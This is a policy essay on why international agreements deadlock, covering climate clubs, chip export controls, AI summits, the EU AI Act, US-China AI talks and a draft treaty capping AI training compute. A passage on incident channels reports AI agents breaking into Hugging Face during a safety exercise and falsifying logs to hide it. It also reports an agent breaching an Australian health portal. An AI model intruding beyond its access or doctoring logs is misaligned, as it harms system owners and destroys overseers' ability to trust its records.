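Neither treaty punishes countries that stay out. The American economist William Nordhaus argued in "Climate Clubs" (2015) that most voluntary agreements on shared problems fail for this reason. He proposed that willing countries form a club without waiting for every country to join. Each member would keep its domestic price for carbon emissions at or above an agreed minimum and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from outsiders. A uniform tariff is simpler than one based on each product's emissions and gives outsiders a stronger reason to join.

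Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and simulated carbon prices of $12.50, $25, $50 and $100 a ton, each with tariffs from 0 to 10 percent. Without a tariff, any coalition that held together did little more than its members would have done separately. At the two lower carbon prices, tariffs of a few percent brought in all or nearly all the regions. At $50 a ton, the coalition needed a tariff of around 5 percent to do well. At $100, even a 10 percent tariff did not attract broad participation.

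A strict club needs harsher penalties and, like the Montreal Protocol, enough members at the start for those penalties to hurt. Suppose joining would cost a country 4 a year, and it sells the club goods worth 200 a year. A 3 percent tariff would cost it 6, so it joins. If the club is smaller and buys only 100, the tariff costs the country 3 and it stays out. If the club doubles its carbon price, the cost of joining rises fourfold, to 16, because each further cut in emissions is harder. Even a club that buys 200 would then need a tariff above 8 percent.

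The members must also agree on the penalty tariff. A government that imports a lot from an outsider will want a lower one, so the members can deadlock over the tariff as they might have over the carbon price. The tariff may benefit the members, since a tariff in a large market can push foreign sellers to cut their prices, but only if the outsiders do not retaliate. Nordhaus wanted to change international trade law to permit the tariffs and forbid retaliation, but the World Trade Organization in practice makes such changes by consensus, so the countries facing the tariffs could block them.

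The European Union is an example of a large market acting alone. Since January 2026 it has applied a carbon charge to imports of steel, cement and some other goods, without needing its trading partners' consent. However, the charge depends on the emissions from making the product, so it is a weaker penalty than the one Nordhaus proposed. India, China and Russia have objected to it.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

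Export controls burden outsiders directly, because members refuse to sell them the technology. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on sales to communist countries through a committee called CoCom. A member could not sell a listed item to those countries unless all the others agreed to an exception, so a single veto kept the embargo in place.

CoCom closed in 1994. Two years later, 33 governments, including Russia's, set up the Wassenaar Arrangement, which now has 42 members, not including China. The members agree by consensus on lists of weapons and of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Each member then writes the lists into its own law and decides for itself which exports to license. No member can stop another's sale, but any member can stop a new item from joining the lists, which keeps that item free of control. CoCom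 had the same unanimity rule, but its vetoes kept technology under control because the default was different, as with Tsebelis's budgets.

After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia blocked many additions to the Wassenaar control lists. Members still agreed on some changes, but not on controls for several important technologies, including quantum computers and advanced chip-making equipment. Spain introduced national controls on some of these items in 2023, followed by Britain in April 2024 and the United States that September. The American rules removed the licence requirement for many exports to countries with equivalent controls, which gave other governments a reason to adopt such controls. In September 2025 the European Commission added items that Wassenaar members had failed to approve to the EU-wide control list.

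None of these governments had to leave Wassenaar, because its lists set only a minimum. They kept the old controls, which still bind Russia politically, and added their own. They could not have created a mandate to negotiate a treaty this way, because that needs a joint decision. The drawback is that definitions and starting dates differ between countries, and a company refused a licence in one country may have a competitor in another that needs none.

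### Chip-making machines and lost sales

In October 2022 the United States barred its companies from selling China the equipment for making advanced chips. American companies lead in several kinds of this equipment but not in lithography, the step that prints circuits on silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which the Netherlands had already kept out of China under American pressure. Two Japanese companies also matter: Nikon competes with ASML in the previous generation of machines, and Tokyo Electron makes many of the other tools used in chipmaking.

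Suppose a Chinese customer spends 30 a year on equipment, 10 in each of the three countries, and any supplier can replace another.

| Countries that stop selling | American sales | Dutch sales | Japanese sales | Equipment the customer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| United States | 0 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| United States and Netherlands | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

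If the United States acts alone, its companies lose 10 and the customer loses nothing. Each country that joins makes staying out more profitable for the rest. Once only Japan is left, joining would cost it 30, though its decision is the only one that affects what the customer can buy. This is a weakest-link problem in which suppliers have an added incentive to stay out, because they can take their partners' business. Real machines are less interchangeable than in this example, so American controls did some damage even when the United States acted alone.

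The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in January 2023 but never published it. Japan began to control exports of 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July, and the Netherlands began to require licences for some of ASML's second-tier machines in September. Neither measure named China. The United States had leverage as well as arguments, because many foreign machines contain American parts or depend on American technology, and it claims legal authority over them. When it extended this claim in December 2024, it exempted equipment from countries with suitable controls of their own, including Japan and the Netherlands. Allies could therefore write their own rules or be subject to American ones.

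The governments have quarrelled about sales ever since. China bought more than a third of what ASML sold in 2024, partly because Chinese factories were stocking up before further restrictions. That September ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said the American campaign was becoming more "economically motivated". American companies complained that foreign rivals could still supply and repair equipment for customers the Americans had to refuse. In October 2025 a committee of the US House of Representatives reported that the five largest toolmakers, three of them American, had sold China equipment worth $38 billion in 2024. It blamed the sales on differences between the three countries' rules and asked for tighter ones.

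In January 2026 the United States agreed to consider licences for exporting Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip that it had previously kept out of China. An American company might now sell such chips to China while ASML and Tokyo Electron were still giving up sales to prevent China from making them. The United States also allowed the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix to bring American equipment into their Chinese factories during 2026. Each exception has a reason but also makes it harder for the United States to persuade other allies to make sacrifices.

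### How much the group has to control

A willing group should go ahead if its own restraint would achieve something without the rest. Even a small group is worth having for a ban on mines, because each country that clears its minefields and destroys its stocks saves lives at home. But members that border Russia cannot make a war with it less brutal by giving up their own mines, because they do not control Russia's. The mine ban treaty did well at saving lives in member countries for more than 25 years before five of them began to care whether it would make such a war less brutal.

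Three countries controlled almost all of the supply of the most advanced chip-making equipment, so a deal between them could hold back a much larger country outside it. Almost any other supplier of such machines would have undone the deal. Because wider participation would have added little, a secret understanding between three governments achieved more than the 42 in the Wassenaar Arrangement could.

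That control can shrink, partly because export controls give Chinese companies that cannot buy the best machines a strong reason to develop their own. In 2023 the Chinese manufacturer SMIC made unexpectedly advanced chips with older imported equipment. Press reports in December 2025 described a Chinese prototype of the most advanced type of lithography machine, though it had not yet made a working chip. The export controls have probably delayed Chinese chipmaking by several years, and how useful that delay is depends on what governments do with the time.

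The group also has to be able to do without whatever the outsider controls. In October 2025 China announced sweeping limits on exports of rare earths, metals that makers of chips, cars and weapons need. Within weeks the United States postponed for a year a rule that would have extended its trade blacklist to thousands of Chinese subsidiaries, and China suspended most of its new limits for the same period. Although the United States and its partners could refuse to sell China the machines, they had no quick replacement for its metals.

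## Where governments divide over advanced AI

No treaty limits how powerful an AI system may be or who may build one. Governments have issued declarations about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, and the European Union has passed a law on AI. But governments still disagree about how much progress to give up for safety, what poorer countries should receive, whether developers may publish their models, and whether rivals can follow the same rules while competing for the lead.

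### Safety against speed

Since 2023 governments have discussed advanced AI at a series of summits, none of which produced binding rules.

| Summit | Who signed | Who did not | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union | No notable refusals | A warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the European Union | China | A promise to work out shared thresholds for severe risks |
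| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 governments and organisations, including China and India | The United States and Britain | Support for inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China | No major AI power | Voluntary cooperation, with an emphasis on spreading the benefits |

The Paris statement contained none of the thresholds promised in Seoul, which would have defined when a model becomes too dangerous to release without further safeguards. France had renamed the meeting an "action" summit and given investment and jobs a larger place in the programme.

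The United States and Britain had different reasons for refusing to sign the summit statement in Paris. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, warned the summit that too much regulation could kill a new industry just as it was taking off. The British government said that the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did not adequately address national security. A stronger passage on security might have won over Britain, but it would not have satisfied an American government that objected to regulation.

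Both countries signed in New Delhi a year later. The American position had hardly changed. The head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said at the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could sign because it opposed nothing in the declaration.

Free-riding explains part of this record. Governments that expect others to bear the burden will sign a declaration and then put off the difficult part, as they did with the thresholds. But a free-rider has no reason to reject a statement that places no burden on it, and the United States rejected one in Paris. The American refusals fit better with the view that some governments want no agreement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes President Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology.

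Some members of Congress want far more restraint than the president does, so he does not seem to be using a reluctant legislature as an excuse either. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, called in November 2026 for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every field.

This judgement would change if the United States strictly limited its own companies but refused to put those limits in an agreement until China accepted them too, which would suggest that it feared being exploited. If a later president with different views on regulation also refused to negotiate, the cause would have to be something more lasting than one administration's preferences, such as the country's lead in the technology.

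### The European Union, where governments can vote

The same trade-off divided the European Union, although its governments can outvote each other. Most laws need the support of at least 15 of the 27 members, representing at least 65 percent of the population. Members with more than 35 percent of the population can block a law, but only if at least four of them oppose it. The European Parliament must also agree.

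In 2023, as the European Union was completing its AI Act, the European Parliament wanted binding duties for companies that make general-purpose models. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead, at first without penalties. They argued that the law should regulate how people use AI, not the underlying models. France and Germany also had young companies to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which hoped to compete with American companies.

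These three countries have about 47 percent of the Union's population, so they needed only one ally to form a blocking minority. Spain, which was chairing the governments' talks, sought a compromise with light duties for most models and heavier ones for the most powerful.

Negotiators agreed on a version of this in December. Companies must document their general-purpose models and publish a summary of the training data. If training a model took more than 10^25 calculations, the law presumes that it could cause large-scale harm, and its maker must also test for severe risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. France held out for changes until the last days, but in February 2024 the ambassadors of all 27 governments endorsed the text.

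So no government was outvoted. Majority voting mattered because France could not have stopped the law alone and had to weigh what it could gain by holding out against the risk of losing its allies. But majority voting did not remove the largest members' objections, and the others still had to offer them terms they would accept.

The bargaining view explains this dispute best. Both sides preferred a common law to none, since separate national laws would have divided the European market. They could also compromise by adjusting how many models faced the heavier duties. If France had voted against the final text after winning concessions, it would have seemed more likely that France wanted no rules for these models.

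Voting also made it easier to loosen the law afterwards. The Act's duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or assessing borrowers, were due to begin in August 2026, but the technical standards telling companies how to comply were late. Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in June 2025. In November France and Germany asked for a one-year delay, and the European Commission proposed a longer one. In 2026 the Union moved the start to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

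The duties would have begun automatically if governments had failed to agree on a delay. Under unanimity, a single government that preferred the original timetable could have kept it by refusing to vote for a delay. Under majority voting, one government could not block the delay alone. As in the earlier example of controls that expire, it mattered what would happen if governments did not agree.

The postponement is weak evidence that European governments have turned against restraining frontier AI, because it did not cover the duties for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025. Late standards are also a reasonable ground for delay. That explanation will be less credible if governments delay the postponed duties again once the standards exist.

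### Safety against access for poorer countries

Most countries have no company that could build a frontier model. Their governments worry about the dangers, but also about having to buy the technology on other countries' terms, or not getting it at all.

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created an annual meeting on AI governance and a scientific panel of 40 experts. The panel summarises the evidence on AI's risks and benefits but does not prescribe policy. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the United Nations' mandate. The panel can help governments resolve disagreements about how dangerous the technology is, but not about who should pay to reduce the danger.

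The annual UN meeting on AI governance exists to make governance reflect the priorities of all nations, "not just the most technologically advanced", according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. It first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, compares what the delegations said there.

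The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to be based on international human rights law, while the statement by the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. The division was not simply between rich and poor, because Japan's statement did not mention human rights either, and Uruguay is not among the leading AI powers. Many delegations called for some coordination of rules, but they said little about where governments should meet to keep AI from threatening peace or security.

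Access to AI and the ability to govern its use came up throughout the statements. According to EJIL: Talk!, this is the theme most likely to produce commitments. If so, the dispute is mainly about terms, and a package deal might settle it. The example below uses invented numbers for each group's gain or loss compared with having no agreement.

| Proposal | Countries that lead in AI | Poorer countries |
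|---|---|---|
| Safety rules alone | 3 | −1 |
| Access alone | −2 | 3 |
| Safety rules, with access through money and computing time | 1 | 2 |
| Safety rules, with access through models anyone can alter | −1.5 | 2 |

Neither safety rules nor access can pass alone, because each helps one group at the other's expense, creating a trade-off deadlock. Combining them makes both groups better off, as the ozone fund did in the case of refrigerators. But the form of access can matter as much as the amount. The last row assumes that widely available models weaken the safety rules and reduce their benefit to the leading countries from 3 to 0.5. Those countries would then reject the package, much as the United States refused to relax export controls in return for inspections of biological facilities.

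If rich countries offered generous funding and computing time and poorer ones still rejected safety rules, disagreement over terms would no longer be a good explanation for the deadlock. The poorer countries would probably be objecting to the rules themselves, perhaps because they saw them as a way to keep competitors out. If everyone accepted the package but the rich countries then argued over which of them should pay, free-riding would be the better explanation.

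### Openness against security

A developer can publish a model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model, study it or remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw the weights. Publishing weights gives poorer countries cheap access and makes everyone less dependent on a few companies, but it also gives access to criminals and hostile governments.

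The United Nations programme grouped open models, open data and open-source software with computing power, as ways to help developing countries. It put safe and secure AI under a different heading, although the decision to publish a model affects both safety and the help those countries get.

In July 2025 the United States and China each published an AI plan that encouraged open models, so governments do not divide over these models along the usual lines. The European Union's AI Act exempts openly published models from some duties, unless they are powerful enough to count as a large-scale risk. Few governments have argued for strict limits, so open models have not caused a major confrontation like the one over autonomous weapons.

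They may be reluctant partly because restraint by a single country achieves little. Suppose companies in five countries can build a dangerous model, and in each country the chance that a company will publish it within a year is 10 percent. The chance that at least one company publishes is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. The table shows how this chance changes as more countries forbid publication.

| Countries that forbid publication | Chance that someone publishes | Reduction from the latest ban |
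|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.0% | |
| 1 | 34.4% | 6.6 points |
| 2 | 27.1% | 7.3 points |
| 3 | 19.0% | 8.1 points |
| 4 | 10.0% | 9.0 points |
| 5 | 0% | 10.0 points |

If a publication ban is as bad for each of five countries as 8 percentage points of added risk, no country will adopt one first. But once two have banned publication, the third gains slightly more than it loses by joining them, and the remaining two gain even more. All five would be better off with a joint ban, yet they could remain without one because none wants to go first.

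This is a milder form of the assurance problem described in the discussion of weakest-link goods, because each ban does some good on its own. Of the four explanations, it seems to fit best, but the evidence is thin. An offer by a government to restrict publication if its rivals did the same would support this explanation. If a government refused even when its rivals were willing to restrict publication, that would show it values open models in their own right, perhaps because they spread its companies' technology abroad. The case would then be closer to Deadlock.

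### Shared rules against national advantage

The United States and China lead in AI, and neither will readily accept a limit that might let the other overtake it. They held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no regular meetings followed. They discussed it again in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry, quoted in Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the two sides.

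A few days later Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to continue and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese foreign ministry called it the "China-US AI Dialogue".

Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use it. The Chinese ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference has not delayed the talks, but it could cause trouble in a written agreement. Many researchers reserve the word for systems far beyond today's, so a rule about superintelligence might seem not to apply to existing ones.

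The agreement's lack of detail is a bigger problem. The White House gave no starting date for the channel, and InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it and what information each side would share. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash.

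Whether the channel would work depends on these details. In the same article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche wondered how either government could assure the other that an AI agent found in its infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks with little supervision. Suppose Chinese officials find an American agent in a hospital network and think an accident and an attack are equally likely. If the United States would call it an accident in either case, the officials learn nothing from its message and still put the chance of an attack at 50 percent.

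Now suppose the United States must send technical records, which it could produce after 90 percent of accidents but could fake convincingly after only 30 percent of attacks. If the records arrive, the chance that the incident was an attack falls to 25 percent. If they do not, it rises to almost 88 percent. The channel is now informative, but a government that cannot produce the records looks guilty. If genuine records were available after only half of all accidents, receiving them would reduce the chance of an attack only to about 38 percent.

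Good records of AI incidents may be hard to get. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in July 2026 and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the US and Chinese governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share. Records that prove an accident may also reveal how a company's systems work, so he expected the channel's survival to depend partly on how well it protected sensitive information.

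Chinese participants seem to want more than a telephone line. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reproduces three suggestions for the November dialogue from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. China and the United States could agree on how to grade risks; settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen to a government that fails to report one; and bring other countries into the discussion. The last idea would be difficult for an American government that rejects global governance, even if it accepted the other two.

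Bessent's aims were more modest. He expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Abiri (2026) argued in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Exchanging testing methods would help with that, but would not oblige anyone to use them.

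Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The next round of the official dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by Taiwan's UDN.

After Shenzhen, Bessent said that the two presidents had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions. VOA reported that no written statement included this. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* says the Chinese account mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems, and asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or someone would have to confirm each strike. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published that agreement.

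Concern about relative gains best explains this division. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to approve talks. Chan thought an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former American official, told a panel that cooperation was harder because China was close enough to believe it could catch up. Each government can accept a channel for talks that does not limit its capabilities, but a limit on capabilities would affect who wins.

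If this explanation is right, the United States should become less willing to talk about limits as China narrows the gap, while a country certain of its lead should be more willing to accept rules that preserve it. If the United States became more interested in limits as China caught up, it would be because it feared the technology more than it feared China. If both governments said they would accept the same limit but could not agree on how to verify it, the main obstacle would be cheating, which inspection might solve.

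### What the incidents of 2026 changed

After the attack on Hugging Face, Australia reported a similar incident, in which it said an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal. Such incidents make the danger harder to dismiss, so they could have enlarged the win-set, the range of agreements that governments can get approved at home.

The clearest change is in how the United States and China talk to each other. The American government rejected global governance of AI in February, but by September it was discussing the risks with China, its main rival. These positions are compatible because a private channel between two governments is not global governance. The talks were also part of a wider trade settlement, and Chan attributed them to American confidence rather than alarm. The incidents gave the two governments a practical subject to discuss, but the talks might have begun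 without them.

Their commitments have not kept pace with their talks.

| Subject | What the two governments have discussed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| AI incidents | A channel for warnings, agreed in September | The starting date, the definition of an incident and the information to share |
| Testing before release | An exchange of methods | Any duty to test, or to withhold a model that fails |
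| Military decisions | Human involvement, agreed orally according to Bessent | Which decisions count, what involvement means and how to check it |

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither the United States nor China has explained how anyone would monitor their understanding on military AI. Bessent stressed that the understanding would not stop either country from seeking a technological advantage. The United States has meanwhile added restrictions on Chinese organisations that rent advanced chips in foreign data centres. Xi asked in Shenzhen for more coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Diario Correo's *APEC 2026* (2026), which cites the Chinese state news agency. His request and the American restrictions are consistent with both governments fearing accidents while still seeking an advantage.

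Wider groups have also made more encouraging statements. Chen Xu, the Chinese official who chaired the preparatory meetings for the Shenzhen summit, said that APEC members had reached an "important consensus" on AI and were focusing on its safe use, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). Members can easily reach such a consensus if none of them has to make concessions.

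The Geneva dialogue took place just before the Hugging Face attack, so statements made there cannot show how most governments reacted to it. The dialogue's next meeting, in New York in May 2027, will provide better evidence. If governments that spoke mainly about access in Geneva ask for common safety rules in New York, the incidents may have changed what they want.

A test could come sooner for the United States and China. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي*. The two governments are still quarrelling over rare earths. If the trade talks broke down and they kept the AI channel open, that would be good evidence that they value the channel for its own sake.

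## How a coalition to restrain advanced AI could deadlock, and rules meant to prevent it

If the United States and China went further than they did in 2026 and agreed to limit how powerful an AI system may be, they would have to express the limit as a number. The right number would change as developers learned to do more with the same computing power, so the two governments would have to keep making joint decisions for as long as the limit lasted. They could deadlock over any of them.

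### The draft agreement of November 2025

Researchers have been drafting such limits for several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft of fifteen articles with a commentary on each. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers catastrophe the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. They want to halt progress towards it until people know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades.

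Before a new AI system is trained, nobody can reliably predict what it will be able to do, so the draft limits the number of calculations used in training.

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | Anyone may train without approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | The developer must report the code and data beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
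| Above 10^24 | Banned, with possible exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology |

The upper threshold is a tenth of the one at which European law presumes that a model could cause large-scale harm. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the upper threshold. People could keep using those models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 calculations.

The draft would require owners to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in facilities open to inspectors. It would also ban research that would make training much more efficient, since better algorithms can take the place of computing power.

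### Two governments with a veto

An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement by consensus. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General would track chips, test models and update the thresholds. Either council member could veto the technical body's decisions. Other countries could join the agreement and suggest amendments, but an amendment would take effect only once the council agreed.

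Scher and colleagues favor this design because no agreement would work without the two leading AI powers, and because an agreement can adapt faster when fewer governments have to consent to a change. They say the technical body can act quickly, while the veto protects the public from officials who impose needless restrictions. They also argue that requiring consensus makes the agreement hard to weaken under short-term political pressure.

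The same team had earlier proposed a very different council as part of a draft treaty, which MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* describes as preliminary. MIRI's *Article III* would have given the council 15 members, including the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council. If the members did not reach consensus within 24 hours, a simple majority of those present and voting could decide. Ten members made a quorum, so six votes could have changed a threshold over the objections of both the United States and China, and it is hard to imagine either country agreeing to that.

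### One decision under three rules

Suppose the technical body finds that models trained with fewer than 10^22 calculations, which nobody has to report, are becoming dangerous. It lowers the monitoring threshold to a third of its present level. The United States supports the change and China objects, though the roles could easily be reversed.

The draft has one procedure for ordinary changes and another for urgent ones. Under Article III, the technical body proposes ordinary changes, but Article XIV lets it make them itself, subject to the council's veto. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can put a change into effect at once, but it lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

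The table compares these procedures with a third rule, not in the draft, under which a change stands until both members agree to reverse it.

| China's response | Urgent change: lapses unless both approve | Ordinary change: stands unless one vetoes it | Stands until both agree to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| Does not respond | Lapses after thirty days | Stands | Stands |
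| Objects | Lapses after thirty days | Falls | Stands |

If China objects, the old threshold returns under both of the draft's procedures. The procedures differ only if China does not respond, perhaps because its ministries disagree or because it wants something in return. An ordinary change would then remain in force, but an urgent one would lapse, so China could undo the most important changes just by not responding.

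Under the third rule, the United States could keep the lower threshold in force by refusing to reverse it. As in the earlier example of controls that lapse, the two governments hold the same vetoes, but those vetoes now protect a different policy. However, a government that accepted this rule would be letting an international official tighten the limits on its companies, and it could undo them only with its main rival's agreement.

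The draft leaves open two questions that could decide such a dispute: whether China could veto an urgent change before the thirty days were up, and whether the Director-General could reissue the change on the thirty-first day. If the Director-General could reissue it, the temporary power would in effect be permanent. China alone could not dismiss the Director-General, because dismissal also takes consensus, but it could refuse to agree to a second term.

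### What delay costs

While the members argue, developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests and estimated a faster decline, though one broadly consistent with earlier estimates. According to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, the amount needed falls severalfold each year, "possibly even ten times or more".

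The table shows how much an unchanged threshold loosens at three possible rates. An entry of 9 means a training run within the threshold can achieve what once took nine times as many calculations.

| Time without a change | Threefold progress a year | Sixfold progress a year | Tenfold progress a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 year | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 years | 9 | 36 | 100 |

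A thirty-day delay does little harm, but a two-year veto does a great deal. Today, 16 unmonitored H100s would need about two years to train a banned model that takes 10^24 calculations. Two years from now, the same chips could match that model in 81 days if training efficiency triples each year, or in 20 days if it rises sixfold each year.

Chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing power each year. Combined with a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms, this would make a given level of AI ability about 15 times cheaper to reach after two years, so many more people could afford to break the rules.

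All these rates are uncertain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its much higher figure by tracking the least computing power any model had used to reach each level of ability, but the result depends on subjective weights. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, may alone have cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years' progress at the threefold rate.

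The agreement's ban on research into better algorithms would slow progress if governments could enforce it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports the thesis that most measured progress came from a few methods whose benefits depend on the size of the training run. If these methods help large runs most, thresholds as low as the draft's would loosen more slowly than the table suggests.

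Still, a fixed threshold becomes less strict over time unless research stops completely. Scher and colleagues are right that requiring consensus would make the threshold hard to raise, but it would also make it equally hard to lower, which members would have to do just to keep the limit as strict as it was.

### Vetoes over training and inspection

Some of the draft's vetoes favour the stricter member. Training runs between the two thresholds need approval from both countries' inspectors, so if China refused to lower the upper threshold, American inspectors could turn down the larger runs one by one. Chinese inspectors could retaliate by turning down American runs, and both countries might end up with less AI training than either wanted. Deadlock does more damage below the lower threshold, where runs need no approval.

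Either power could also block action against itself. A short-notice "challenge" inspection of a suspected site would need the council's consensus, so a council member that was hiding a data centre could veto it. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. A ruling that a member had broken the agreement would apparently need consensus as well.

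Each power would therefore depend on its own intelligence agencies to catch the other cheating, and on its own strength to respond. Article XII permits sabotage or military strikes against AI facilities as a last resort, if there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. Under Article II, anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation counts as trying to build it. Lowering a limit would mean that more activities could be used to justify an attack, which gives a government another reason to veto the change.

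### What would divide the members

Verification is likely to cause the first quarrels. AI is in one respect easier to inspect than biology, because training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips, which use a lot of electricity and give off heat that satellites can detect. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100 chips, but that groups of fewer than 100 might be quite hard to find. They estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

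Inspectors would have to check how the chips are being used as well as where they are. They would need to see training code and data, interview researchers, and monitor military and intelligence computing facilities. The draft allows less intrusive methods at sensitive sites, but acknowledges that this could seem unfair. These exceptions would also make the checks weakest where each side most suspects the other. Chips that could securely report their own use would help, but the draft estimates that they would take two to five years to develop.

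The draft also calls for governments to offer asylum to people who report violations. Scher and colleagues considered paying informants too, but noted that this might look like bribing citizens to betray their countries. Taiwan is another difficulty because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as its territory. They suggest that Taiwan accept inspections and declare itself bound without formally joining, as it has done with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

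Members would also disagree about how much to sacrifice. The halt would allow specialised systems for medicine and industry, but the authors concede that it would forgo useful AI and hurt companies and financial markets. Suppose a government values the growth and medical progress lost in a year's delay at 2 units, and the losses from an AI catastrophe at 100. It will support another year only if it thinks the delay lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than 2 percentage points. Two governments that share these values will therefore disagree about continuing if one expects a reduction of 3 points and the other expects 1.

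The United States and China might object to a halt for opposite reasons. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its technological lead, although they estimate that a Chinese company could catch up within about six months if only the United States paused. China might object that a halt would help whichever country had better models and more chips, since both could keep running their existing models. The council would have to approve sales of chip-making equipment between members by consensus, so the United States could keep blocking China's access to it. China might then offer to accept a lower training threshold in exchange for the equipment. Such a deal could end a deadlock, but it would also tempt both governments to block changes they did not mind so that they had something to trade.

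Lifting the restrictions could be the hardest decision. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until researchers have had years of success in solving alignment problems and agree on how to control superintelligence, and until there is strong protection against misuse. Governments could reasonably disagree about whether these conditions had been met, and if the decision required consensus, the most cautious member could prolong the halt indefinitely.

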